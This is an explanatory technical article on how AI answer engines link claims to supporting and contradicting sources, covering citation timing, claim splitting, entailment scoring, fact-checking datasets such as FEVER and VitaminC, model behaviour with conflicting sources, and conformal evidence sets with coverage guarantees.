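# How AI Answers Show Supporting and Contradicting Evidence, and What Users Can Check

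## How an AI answer is connected to its sources

An answer engine is an AI system that searches for material before it replies, then writes a prose reply with sources attached. ChatGPT does this when it searches the web, and so do Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot. An evidence trail is the set of links from each statement in the reply to the passages offered as support for it. A reader who doubts a statement can follow its link to check the source. How much the reader learns depends on how the system made the link and on which passages it found but didn't link.

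Most such systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches passages and a large language model then writes an answer from them.

### One question from search to citation

Suppose someone asks who directed the film *Titanic*, when it came out and how many Oscars it won. The system turns the question into search queries and retrieves passages. Two of them might be the sample texts in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the manual for a tool that compares answers with reference texts. The sample from Simple Wikipedia names James Cameron as director and gives a release date of 19 December 1997 and a total of 11 Oscars. The sample from Rotten Tomatoes, a film review site, also names Cameron and describes the ship, but it gives no release date and mentions no awards. A third passage, invented for this example, comes from a fan page that lists only ten Oscars.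 These three passages form the candidate pool, which is everything retrieved for the question, whether or not the user sees it.

The system then assembles a prompt. *Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024) describes this prompt as containing the user's question, the retrieved sources, and an instruction to write a self-contained answer based on them. The system then writes, "*Titanic*, directed by James Cameron, opened in December 1997 and won 11 Academy Awards." The sentence ends with one citation, a link to the Rotten Tomatoes passage.

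Current products can search in several steps. In OpenAI's web search tool, the model can run a search, open a page and look for text within it, and a reasoning model can refine its queries as it reads the results. The model can also decide not to search, in which case there is no web page to cite. Developers set how much of the search results the model gets before it writes, so a page can be among the results even though much of its text never reaches the model.

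A standard RAG system does not cite its sources unless its designers add a mechanism for doing so, according to *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025). The model receives the question and the passages as one long text, and nothing records which passage a given word came from as the model generates the answer.

### Provenance, attribution and citation

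Provenance is where content came from. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) traces it in four directions: to the model that wrote the text, components inside that model, its training data, and external data such as retrieved pages. The figure of 11 awards could have come from the Simple Wikipedia passage or, just as easily, from the training data, since such a well-known fact appears on many web pages.

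Attribution means assigning a statement to a source. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) defines it as the capacity to back up a statement with evidence, often in the form of references. A citation is the visible mark of an attribution, such as a number or a link.

An answer can be attributed to sources without showing the user any citations. In a few of the systems that Schreieder and colleagues reviewed, the model writes citations only into an intermediate text that the user never sees. An answer can also cite a page that the model did not use. For example, a model might write "11 Academy Awards" from memory, and the software might then link a page that happens to give the same number. That citation is correct because the page supports the statement, but it is not faithful because the model did not rely on the page.

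### When the system attaches the citation, and what it points to

A system can have the model write citations along with the answer, or it can add them after the answer is finished. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) lists WebGPT and GopherCite, two early research systems, under the first approach and RARR and LaMDA under the second. According to the survey, citing while writing grounds the answer more firmly in facts, while citing afterwards is more flexible. *C²-Cite* (2026) adds that writing everything in one pass is efficient but depends on how well the model follows the prompt's citation format, whereas tracing sources afterwards works with untuned models but requires a second stage of computation.

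In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citing while writing with citing afterwards on four datasets. On ALCE, a benchmark of questions that call for cited answers, the most elaborate method that cites afterwards found 75% of the sources in the answer key, against 37% for its counterpart that cites while writing. It also scored higher on a measure that penalises wrong citations. On FEVER, a collection of claims for fact-checking, citing while writing found far fewer of the listed sources (27% against 74%) but scored higher on that measure (94% against 75%), so the choice there seems to be between finding more sources and citing more accurately.

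Two library experts also checked samples by hand. They found fabricated or out-of-collection citations in 41% of the responses with simultaneous citations and 37% of the others. This is evidence against the idea that simultaneous citation is better grounded, but a four-point difference is weak evidence. The expected time saving did not appear either, as the elaborate methods that cite while writing were slower.

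I would not apply these percentages to current products, because all but one of the methods ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model.

The result most likely to hold up is that, on FEVER, retrieval changed the score more than citation timing did. Giving the model retrieved passages raised the score for simultaneous citation from 27% to 77%.

Citations also differ in how much text they point to. Of the papers surveyed by Schreieder and colleagues, 43% cite whole documents, 40% cite paragraphs, and only 12% cite single sentences. When an answer links to a long report without quoting it, the reader has to find the relevant line herself.

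Current AI products differ in how precisely their citations identify a source. OpenAI's citations give a web page's address and title, and the start and end positions of the part of the answer that draws on it, but they don't locate the supporting passage on the page. Anthropic's *Citations*, the manual for a feature that cites documents supplied by the developer, describes a more precise method. The software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, and each citation returns the quoted text with its character positions or, for a PDF, its page numbers. In the manual's example, an answer that the grass is green and the sky is blue has a separate citation for each claim. The model also reads a document's title and any background note the developer adds, but it can't cite either.

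### Splitting an answer into claims

The *Titanic* sentence carries three claims and one citation:

- James Cameron directed *Titanic*.
- *Titanic* opened in December 1997.
- *Titanic* won 11 Academy Awards.

A reader who follows the link to the Rotten Tomatoes passage finds Cameron's name but nothing about the date or the awards. The citation may have been meant only for the director, or for the whole sentence, in which case it is mostly wrong. Its position right after the awards suggests that it supports the awards in particular, which is also wrong. One participant in the study by Venkit and colleagues made this complaint about answer engines in general: "But which part of the information did you take from?"

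Shorter sentences help, but even a short sentence can have the wrong citation. In one of Google Cloud's examples, the sentence "It was released in 1997" cites the Rotten Tomatoes sample, which contains no release year, instead of the other sample, which does.

Researchers split answers into atomic claims, statements they can judge one at a time. The method owes much to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which used short biographies written by language models and defined an atomic fact as a short sentence conveying one piece of information. The ChatGPT sentences in the study contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A single label for such a sentence is misleading because it either hides the unsupported facts or dismisses the supported ones.

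Google Cloud's tool treats each sentence as one claim and cites a source only if the whole sentence is supported. It returns no citation for "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet", although Winslet was in the film. The user can tell that something in the sentence lacks support, but not which name to doubt.

*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) sets four conditions for an atomic claim: it must be indivisible, keep the meaning of the original, be worth verifying (which excludes opinions and commonplaces), and make sense without the surrounding text. To meet the last condition, a splitter has to replace "it" with "*Titanic*" in "It was released in 1997" before anyone can check the claim on its own.

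It can be hard to decide whether a claim is indivisible. *Molecular Facts* (2024) gives the example of a sentence saying that a woman was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986, which can be left whole or split into three facts about the medal, the event and the year. The paper also reports a comparison in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the splitting method. A figure such as "90% of claims supported" therefore depends partly on how the text was split.

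*PaperTrail* (2026), an interface for questions about scholarly papers, splits both the papers and the answers into claims and matches the two sets. This shows what an answer left out as well as what it got wrong.

### The entailment scorer

Once the claims are separated, the system compares each one with each passage using an entailment scorer, a model that rates how strongly a passage supports or contradicts a claim. Three claims and three passages make nine pairs, and a long answer with many passages makes far too many for a person to read.

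The scorer comes from natural language inference, a standard task in language research. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of methods for checking generated text against its source, describes the task as deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. A model learns to do this from labelled pairs of texts. To check an answer, the model takes the source as the premise and the generated text as the hypothesis, and the probability it gives for entailment is the score.

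Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give each pair of a claim and a passage two probabilities, one that the passage supports the claim and one that it contradicts it. For the claim that *Titanic* won 11 Academy Awards, the Simple Wikipedia passage should get a support probability near one, and the fan page should get a high contradiction probability. Both probabilities should be low for the Rotten Tomatoes passage, because it does not address the awards.

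Low scores for both support and contradiction indicate that the sources don't address a claim, while a high contradiction score indicates that they conflict with it. A tool that reports only support cannot distinguish these cases. Google Cloud's tool gives each answer a support score from 0 to 1 and cites passages that clear a threshold, 0.6 by default. The claim "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" receives no citations, even though the Wikipedia sample names Leonardo DiCaprio as Winslet's co-star. A claim about the film's budget, which neither sample mentions, should also receive no citations.

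The scorer compares texts without checking them against the facts. The claim that *Titanic* won 11 Academy Awards is true, but the fan page contradicts it. A high contradiction score means that a passage and a claim disagree, and someone has to work out which is wrong.

### What a citation list leaves out

An ordinary citation list shows the evidence a system offers for its answer, but not any evidence its search found against it. This is because designers set out to build attribution, which the 2023 survey defines as evidence that substantiates a statement. Jenkins and Cardei note that even methods that put a statistical guarantee on the evidence they return typically model only support.

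In 2024, Venkit and colleagues watched 21 people with doctoral-level training use You.com's chat, Bing Copilot and Perplexity. Nineteen objected that answers to opinionated questions lacked a rounded view. One said the answer conformed to the question even though the cited sources covered both the positives and the negatives. Thirteen noticed listed sources that the answer never cited. In an automated test of the same engines, between 50% and 80% of answers to debate questions were one-sided. The engines have changed since then, so these rates may well be different now.

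A system can still consult sources that it doesn't cite. OpenAI states that inline citations show "only the most relevant references", while a separate field returns every URL the model consulted, often a longer list. Developers who show web results must display the inline citations as prominent links, but they have to request the full list.

Showing users that longer list would not solve the problem either. The fan page would appear beside the Wikipedia page without anything to show that the two disagree about the awards. The model may have read both and rightly preferred Wikipedia, but a reader cannot distinguish that case from one in which every page agreed by looking only at the citations.

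## When a passage supports, contradicts or does not address a claim

A passage supports a claim if the passage alone gives a reader enough reason to accept the claim, and contradicts it if the passage alone gives enough reason to reject it. A passage that does neither does not address the claim, even if it is about the same subject. The Rotten Tomatoes passage is about *Titanic* but does not address the claim about its awards.

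Researchers use various names for these relations. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 185,445 claims to check against Wikipedia, uses the labels supported, refuted and not enough info. Annotators marked a claim supported if the sentences they had selected gave them "strong reason to believe the claim is true", and refuted if the sentences gave them "stronger reason" to believe it false.

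*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) defines these relations between a whole answer and a whole set of passages. The passages support an answer if they entail its central factual content, and they refute it if they contradict even one central claim. In all other cases the evidence is insufficient. By this rule, the Simple Wikipedia passage refutes the answer "*Titanic* opened in 1997 and won ten Oscars", although the passage supports half of the answer.

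Like the entailment scorer's ratings, these labels do not establish whether a claim is true. If the search had returned only the Rotten Tomatoes passage, the true claim of 11 awards would have no support, while the fan page alone would have fully supported the false claim of ten. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *From Evidence to Judgment* that their labels describe the evidence supplied, "not world truth".

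A reader learns even less from the absence of a contradiction. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained language models with a reward of one when a checker found no contradiction between a response and the retrieved documents, and zero otherwise. A response that invented a budget for *Titanic* would earn the full reward if no document mentioned the budget. Training with this reward cut the hallucination rate in long answers by 39%. But a user who sees "no contradictions found" beside a claim still doesn't know whether any source supports it.

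### Hard cases

The label can depend on how much outside knowledge the reader adds. "Shakira is a Colombian singer" doesn't by itself contradict "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships. Thorne and colleagues therefore told annotators to choose "not enough info" unless they found something more explicit, such as a sentence saying that Canada had denied her citizenship. Yet they treated "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" as a refutation of "Fiji's largest island is Kauai", which also takes some outside knowledge. The two labels are consistent if the test is whether both statements could be true together, since an island can't be in both Hawaii and Fiji.

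Researchers classify partial support differently. Qiu and colleagues count it as insufficient. Mishra and colleagues give it a separate label, because having only "useful" and "useless" led models to refuse to answer whenever no single passage was decisive. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026), a measure of how answers handle conflicting sources, counts it as support. In its example, an answer recommends vaccination but notes exceptions, such as people with severe allergies. Two documents back the recommendation and two back the exceptions, and all four count as supporting the answer.

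That rule gives answers credit for including exceptions, but it is too lenient for citations, because readers usually assume a link supports the whole sentence. Splitting the answer into atomic claims leaves far fewer claims that are only partly supported. But it can also separate a recommendation from its exceptions, leaving a claim like "everyone should get vaccinated" that half the documents contradict.

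When a passage and a claim are about different groups of people, the label depends on how general the claim is. In September 2025 Perplexity answered a question by saying that vaccination was strongly recommended for everyone. "Everyone" includes people with severe allergies, so a page that lists them as an exception contradicts the claim. The same page would not address a claim about people without allergies. A study of type 2 diabetes gives at most partial support to a claim about everyone with diabetes, and it doesn't address a claim about type 1.

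Dates cause the same trouble, and writers often leave them out. The statement that 32 countries had legalised same-sex marriage by 2022 does not contradict the claim that 38 have now done so. A statement that there are "currently 37" appears to contradict it, but may come from an older page. If the page has no date, the annotator has to guess.

A hedged finding only partly supports a firm claim. One web page in the dataset from *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports that fasting reduced insulin requirements in "a few small human studies" of people with diabetes. The page supports the claim that small studies found this effect, but it only partly supports the claim that fasting reduces insulin requirements. An answer that cites the page for the second claim overstates the evidence.

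Some passages contain support for both sides of a claim. One page in Liu and colleagues' data reports research suggesting that cats may read human emotions, then concludes that there is no scientific evidence that they can. For the claim "Cats can truly understand human emotions", the human label was "support" and the model's label was "contradict". Neither label seems right on a strict reading, because the page gives no strong reason to believe either side.

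Readers can't tell from the three labels whether sources copied one another. Suppose nine news sites repeat a claim from one press release and a tenth site disputes it. Each copy supports the claim, because someone who read only that copy would have the same reason to accept it, but together the copies are one piece of evidence. Liu and colleagues weigh all documents equally. One of their measures divides the number of contradicting documents by the number that take either side, which gives 1 in 10 here. Counting the press release once would make it 1 in 2.

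Two passages may support a claim only when read together. FEVER includes the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. One Wikipedia page places the riots in Los Angeles County, and another lists that county as the country's most populous. About 17% of FEVER's claims need more than one sentence of evidence.

An entailment scorer that reads one passage at a time will miss support that depends on combining passages, and the usual ways of combining its scores introduce other errors. If the system keeps only the highest support score, a claim can be marked as supported because one passage strongly supports half of it, even when there is no evidence for the other half. If the system averages the scores, neutral passages dilute a clear contradiction. For example, one contradiction score of 0.95 and four of zero average 0.19.

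Qiu and colleagues tested how well different methods can tell whether passages support, contradict or do not address an answer. They used 4,026 examples built from questions that need several facts, and they removed a necessary passage, swapped in irrelevant ones, or altered the answer so that the passages refuted it. On a scale where 1 is perfect and all three labels count equally, averaging the passages' scores reached 0.65. Their own method, which looks at the pattern of scores across all the passages, reached 0.91, and a model that read all the passages at once reached 0.89. Most of the gain seems to come from considering the passages together. Their method did poorly on a different test of whether answers were safe to give, scoring 0.33 at catching unsafe answers, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o.

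### How FEVER and VitaminC got their labels

To build FEVER, annotators read sentences from the introductions of popular Wikipedia pages and wrote short claims, each about a single fact. They then altered the claims by paraphrasing or negating them, replacing a name or relation, or making them more general or more specific. In a separate step, annotators who did not know the original sentence looked for evidence in Wikipedia and labelled each claim. They were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on each.

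The "not enough info" label therefore means that an annotator searched Wikipedia and could not settle the claim. It does not describe a particular passage. These claims come with no evidence, so to train a classifier, Thorne and colleagues had to pair them with a sentence from the most similar page or one picked at random. A random sentence is much easier to recognize as not addressing the claim than the Rotten Tomatoes page, which is at least about the right film.

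Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, built the VitaminC dataset from edits to Wikipedia. A classifier picked out about 305,000 edited sentences, and annotators judged that 107,056 of the edits changed a fact. For each of these, writers tried to produce two claims, one that the old sentence supports and the new one contradicts, and one for which the reverse is true. If an edit only added or removed information, they wrote a single claim.

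One such edit changed the number of confirmed coronavirus cases in Kerala, India, as of 14 March 2020, from 19 to 22. The new sentence supports the claim that Kerala had more than 20 cases by that date, and the old sentence contradicts it. In a sample of 100 claims from real edits, about half concerned numbers like this. Schuster and colleagues also had annotators rewrite sentences from FEVER to reverse the label, which added about 163,000 synthetic pairs to the 326,000 from real edits.

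Swapping the old and new sentences in a pair tests whether a model uses the evidence at all. A classifier trained only on FEVER correctly changed its answer in 56% of swaps. With VitaminC added to its training data, it did so in 86%.

A contradiction in VitaminC is still quite different from a dispute between experts. The two sentences are nearly identical and concern the same thing, and an editor replaced one with the other, so the article never contained both at once. Two researchers who disagree about fasting and diabetes may have studied different patients, measured different outcomes and used different definitions of benefit. Both papers remain published, and no edit history shows which one to prefer. Such disputes are also less likely to appear on Wikipedia as one sentence replacing another, because its policy is that editors should describe all points of view in the article.

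Some VitaminC edits involve a real dispute. One edit changed a sentence from saying that spayed animals tend to gain weight to calling this a superstition. The dataset records a reversal, but that shows only that an editor changed the sentence, and vets might well agree with the old version. Doing well on VitaminC shows that a scorer can detect a changed number or word, but not that it can tell whether two studies really conflict, which checking biomedical claims often requires.

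### How often annotators agree on the relation

Researchers usually report agreement between annotators as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. For FEVER, five annotators labelled each of 7,506 claims and reached a kappa of 0.68. For VitaminC, three further annotators labelled 2,000 pairs, and the kappa among the four labels for each pair was 0.71. Both values conventionally count as substantial agreement, but annotators can still reasonably disagree about many individual claims.

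Annotators also miss evidence. Thorne and colleagues asked experts to find every relevant sentence for 1% of the data, with no suggested time limit. Ordinary annotators had found only 72% of the sentences the experts selected, although 95% of the sentences they chose were also in the experts' selection. A system may therefore receive a lower score for citing a good sentence that no annotator recorded.

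Mishra and colleagues report a higher kappa of 0.83 for three reviewers who judged 100 question-document pairs. The reviewers chose between "supports", "partially supports" and "irrelevant", with no label for contradiction, so this figure isn't directly comparable with those for FEVER and VitaminC.

Labelling errors matter more as models improve. Liu and colleagues gathered 2,293 items from existing datasets and asked Gemini 3.5 Flash whether the documents for each claim conflicted. Its answers matched the answer key 93% of the time. They inspected 50 of the roughly 150 mismatches and blamed the answer key for 28, including cases where the correct answer had changed over time. More than half of the model's apparent errors may therefore be labelling errors. Such errors also carry over into any statistical guarantee that researchers calibrate on these labels.

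### Why sources disagree

The right response to a contradiction depends on its cause. Cattan and colleagues collected 458 questions, with an average of nine search results each. Two annotators with linguistic training independently identified the cause of any conflict, then resolved their disagreements, and a third expert reviewed the result. The table gives an example of each category.

| Cause | Question | What the sources contain | What a good answer does |
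|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the *Titanic* set sail? | 10 April 1912; April 1912 | Answers directly, without hedging |
| Complementary answers | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Bus lanes may make buses faster; driving is faster in the US | Combines the answers without presenting them as a debate |
| Differing opinions or research results | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Small studies found benefits; another source advises against it | Describes the disagreement and summarises each side neutrally |
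| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | 35; 37; 38 | Gives the latest figure and may mention older ones |
| Error or misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | 4 April 2017; 30 May 2017 | Gives the correct date and disregards the wrong one |

Complementary answers and differing opinions are the hardest to tell apart. To separate them, Cattan and colleagues ask whether one person could reasonably agree with all the sources at once. Someone can believe that buses are better in one city and cars in another, so those answers are complementary. Sources that call people fundamentally good and fundamentally evil express differing opinions, because no one could reasonably believe both.

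Misinformation can be unintentional. In the *Prison Break* example, 30 May was the date of the season's last episode, so the second source probably mixed up two dates. Only five of the 458 questions fell into the misinformation category. Cattan and colleagues chose questions likely to produce conflicts, so their proportions don't show how common each type is in ordinary searches.

Leaving out the wrong date keeps the answer clear, but the evidence trail should still show the source that gave that date. If the system has rejected the correct source by mistake, users are most likely to notice if they can see that source.

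Such misjudgements are common. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave models 406 of the same questions and asked why the sources conflicted. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the cause correctly 70% of the time, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 61% of the time. They then took 96 questions whose sources agreed and rewrote one source to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52% of these cases as misinformation and reported no conflict in 28%.

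Shuffling the order of the sources also changed the model's label on 9% of questions, compared with 3% when Khatri and colleagues reran the same input. Publication dates made no measurable difference, even when information was outdated. The models seem to have relied instead on wording such as "former" or "as of".

People do better at this task, at least after training. Mishra and colleagues used the same five categories, and pairs of reviewers agreed on 83% of the training examples (kappa 0.77) and 95% of the benchmark examples (kappa 0.92). The reviewers belonged to the research group, so outsiders might agree less often.

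### What models do when sources disagree

Cattan and colleagues also tested models without giving them any advice about conflicts. Each model received a question, its search results and an instruction to cite a source for every sentence. Another model then judged whether the answer handled the conflict as the table recommends. Across six models and settings, it judged that between 59% and 68% of answers did.

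Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its thinking mode, handled 83% of questions well when the sources complemented each other, but only 36% when they gave conflicting opinions. In the failures with conflicting opinions that Cattan and colleagues examined, it gave one view or leaned heavily towards it. When the sources agreed or some were merely outdated, its mistake was to hedge instead of answering plainly. Yet the search results supported 96% of its factual sentences, so an answer can hide a dispute even when nearly every sentence in it is supported.

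When Cattan and colleagues gave the models the correct label for the type of conflict, the share of good answers rose by an average of 24 percentage points. The models could therefore write a suitable answer, but they often failed to identify which kind was needed.

The size of this failure is uncertain. When Khatri and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 88% of its default answers were acceptable, compared with 66% in the original study. For conflicting opinions, 82% were acceptable. They found their automated judge more lenient than the original one, but the model may also have changed since 2025. Supplying the correct type still helped, but by only 7 points. When a model had to predict the type first, its answers improved according to one judge but not another.

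Human agreement doesn't settle which judge is right. Two annotators in the repeat study agreed on 92% of 100 answers, with a kappa of 0.67. The main judge also matched the human labels 92% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.46. This is because about 90% of the answers were acceptable, so a judge that approved everything would have matched the labels nearly as often. The 36% figure is therefore poor evidence of how often models give one-sided answers today. There is much better evidence that models do give such answers, and Venkit and colleagues saw the same fault in commercial answer engines.

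*ConflictRAG* (2026), a system designed to detect and resolve conflicts, also did worst on opinion questions, answering 60% correctly, compared with 72% to 77% for other types. In the repeat study by Khatri and colleagues, however, default answers did worst on outdated information, at 73%.

Liu and colleagues gave three newer models, GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B, conflicting web pages on 100 contested topics and asked for a three-paragraph report on each topic. Between 51% and 54% of the claims in these reports had at least one source supporting them and at least one contradicting them. Asking for balance lowered these figures by less than two percentage points, and a longer set of rules for handling disagreement raised Qwen's to 56%.

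The measure behind these poor results may be unfair to balanced writing. When a report presents two opposing views, each claim may have a source against it, even though the reader has learned about both sides. Liu and colleagues suspect this is why the more detailed instructions did not help. The models are also small, so the results may not apply to the strongest ones.

Pointing out specific conflicts worked better than a general request for care. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Liu and colleagues told models which claims in their first answers had conflicting sources and asked them to try again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved from 85% to 89%, compared with 87% when it was only told to be careful. The second answer was sometimes worse. One model correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore and that only importing and selling it are illegal, then changed its answer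 because several pages contradicted this.

Models also answer when the sources don't address the question. Mishra and colleagues tested four open models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters on 736 questions, including 128 that the retrieved documents could not answer. With a 40-word instruction, the models almost never refused, scoring at most 0.03 out of 1 for refusing at the right times. A detailed prompt of nearly 2,000 words raised the best score only to 0.43. Once trained to judge each document and identify any conflict before answering, every model scored at least 0.83. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may refuse more readily.

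## Separate evidence sets with a statistical guarantee

After an entailment scorer rates the passages, the developer still has to choose the minimum score a passage needs to be shown to the user. If the cut-off is too high, users miss good evidence that the scorer underrated. Lowering it lets in more passages that have little to do with the claim. A developer can pick a round number, such as Google Cloud's 0.6, but won't know how much evidence it will miss.

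Jenkins and Cardei propose Conformal Evidence Sets, a method that chooses the cut-off from data. It uses conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that turns a model's scores into sets with a known error rate. The developer first picks an error level, α. If α is 0.10, the support set should contain at least one passage that really supports the claim for at least 90% of the claims that have such a passage in the candidate pool. The contradiction set should meet the same guarantee for passages that contradict the claim.

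### How the method sets its cut-offs

The method needs calibration claims, which are claims whose supporting and contradicting passages annotators have already marked. The support side works like this:

1. For each pair of a claim and a passage, subtract the support probability from 1. A passage with a support probability of 0.95 gets a score of 0.05, so low scores mean strong evidence.
2. For each calibration claim, look only at the passages that truly support it and keep the lowest score. This is the strictest cut-off that would still have caught one of them.
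3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest. If there are n of them, the threshold is the score at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new claim, put every passage that scores at or below the threshold in the support set.

The method repeats these steps with contradiction probabilities to build the contradicting set. This set has its own threshold because support and contradiction scores are distributed differently. A passage can end up in both sets or in neither.

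Suppose there are 19 calibration claims and α is 0.10. Then k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the threshold is the second-highest of the 19 scores. With only eight claims, 9 × 0.9 is 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there is no ninth score. The method then sets the threshold to infinity and shows every passage. The guarantee still holds, because the full pool includes any supporting passage that exists, but this doesn't help the reader. A usable threshold requires at least nine claims for a 90% target and 19 for a 95% target.

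### Why coverage is at least 1 − α

The argument assumes that the new claim and the calibration claims are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) informally describes a sequence as exchangeable if it is equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are names drawn from a hat without replacement. Here, exchangeability means that the new claim comes from the same mix as the calibration claims, so if they were all shuffled together, nothing about the new one would identify it.

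A new claim with a supporting passage in its pool also has a lowest score among its true supporting passages, although nobody knows which passages those are. Together with the scores from the 19 calibration claims, that makes 20 scores. Because the claims are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 20 ranks. It falls at or below the threshold if it is among the lowest 18, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. When it does, the support set contains a true supporting passage.

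In general the probability is k/(n + 1), and rounding k up keeps it from falling below 1 − α. Tied scores can only raise it. The "+ 1" in the formula counts the new claim. With ten calibration claims and a 90% target, the formula gives the tenth score, for a coverage of 10/11, or 91%. Without the "+ 1", it would give the ninth score, for a coverage of only 9/11, or 82%.

This argument holds even if the scorer is poor, though a poor scorer produces longer lists. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, note that even if the scores were random noise, the sets would reach the target, because they would be random samples large enough to do so.

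### A claim with evidence on both sides

VitaminC, the dataset built from Wikipedia edits, includes the claim that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed on 10 February 2020. One revision of the Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625 cases and another gives 40,627. With α at 0.10, the method puts the first passage in the support set and the second in the contradiction set, which a method that looks only for support doesn't have.

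The system also gives a verdict on each claim. If both sets are empty, it gives none. If only one set contains passages, the verdict follows that set. If both do, the system subtracts the highest contradiction probability in the contradiction set from the highest support probability in the support set. A positive result means "supported" and a negative one means "contradicted". Developers can require a minimum margin, δ, for a verdict, but Jenkins and Cardei set it to zero in their main experiments. With δ at zero, the system withholds a verdict on a claim with passages in both sets only if the two probabilities are equal.

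Suppose the scorer gives the first passage a support probability of 0.95 and the second a contradiction probability of 0.96. The verdict is "contradicted", by a margin of 0.01. The two sets are much more useful here than the verdict, because they show the reader that the figure changed between revisions, and the reader can then look up which one is right.

### Results on VitaminC

Jenkins and Cardei calibrated the method on 2,000 VitaminC claims and tested it on 2,000 others. Each claim's pool held the dataset's own passages for that claim plus six from unrelated entries. They used no search step, so every test claim had evidence in its pool, and 1,196 had both supporting and contradicting evidence.

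The table compares four methods at α = 0.10, all using the same scorer.

| Method | Support coverage | Contradiction coverage | Passages in the average support set | Average share of them correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One best passage | 0.645 | 0.286 | 0.68 | 0.948 |
| Fixed cut-off of 0.7 | 0.752 | 0.542 | 1.66 | 0.601 |
| Conformal, support only | 0.921 | 0 | 3.26 | 0.445 |
| Conformal Evidence Sets | 0.921 | 0.929 | 3.26 | 0.445 |

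Both coverage figures for Conformal Evidence Sets are above the 90% target, but on average, fewer than half of the passages in a support set actually support the claim. A reader will usually find one that does, alongside one or two that don't.

This happens because the threshold is loose. On VitaminC it came out at 0.918, so a passage enters the support set if the scorer gives it a support probability of at least 0.082. The threshold has to be this loose because, for about a tenth of the calibration claims, even the best true supporting passage got a probability below 0.082. VitaminC's passages often differ by a single number or word, and the scorer sometimes gets these badly wrong.

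The one-best-passage method shows only the strongest passage, whether supporting or contradicting, or nothing if no probability reaches 0.5. The passages it shows as support nearly always do support the claim. But it always misses one side when a claim has evidence on both. Most claims in this test do, so the method's coverage would probably be higher on ordinary questions.

The fixed cut-off looks poor mainly because 0.7 is a bad choice for this dataset. When Jenkins and Cardei lowered it to 0.10, coverage was about 0.91 with 3.07 passages, slightly fewer than in the conformal set. Calibration therefore didn't select better passages than a plain cut-off could. Its advantage was finding a suitable cut-off from the calibration claims alone, whereas Jenkins and Cardei found 0.10 by trying different values on the test claims.

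A developer can get shorter lists by accepting more misses. At α = 0.20, the average support set shrinks to 2.03 passages, 57% of them correct, and coverage drops to 0.830. At α = 0.05, coverage rises to 0.966, but the set grows to 4.87 passages, a third of them correct.

The guarantee is weaker for finding evidence on both sides than on either side alone. If the system may miss evidence on each side 10% of the time, it may miss evidence on at least one side up to 20% of the time, so the guarantee for both is only 80%. On the 1,196 claims with evidence on both sides, the system found both kinds 84.3% of the time. A developer who wants a 90% guarantee for both has to set α to 0.05 on each side, which makes the lists longer.

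### One valid passage or all of them

The guarantee is for at least one valid passage, but a claim may have several. On VitaminC, the support set contained every valid passage for only 45.7% of claims. This matters if a missing passage is the most recent or the most authoritative.

Jenkins and Cardei also describe a version that aims to include all of a claim's true supporting passages. Its second calibration step keeps the highest score among those passages instead of the lowest, so the threshold has to be loose enough to include the passage that is hardest to find. This raised the share of claims with a complete support set to 91.6%, but the average set grew from 3.26 passages to 8.31.

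They recommend the complete version for audits and displaying citations, and the ordinary version for human triage, where a reviewer wants at least one trustworthy passage to inspect. That seems reasonable, but they didn't test either version with reviewers. A reviewer doesn't know which of the three or so passages is trustworthy, and has to read a second list for the other side. The coverage figures don't measure how long that takes or whether it leads to better decisions.

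### What 90% means for a single claim

The 90% is an average over claims, so the misses can all fall on the same kind of claim. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B. A method that is always right about group A and always wrong about group B has 90% coverage. In the same way, an evidence tool could find support for every claim about common drugs and for none about rare ones, and still meet its target.

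No conformal method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual case without further assumptions. Developers can calibrate separately for each group, but they need to know in advance which groups matter and have enough labelled claims for each. In VitaminC, support coverage ranged from 0.830 to 0.963 across 13 clusters of Wikipedia pages. Jenkins and Cardei think chance explains most of the spread.

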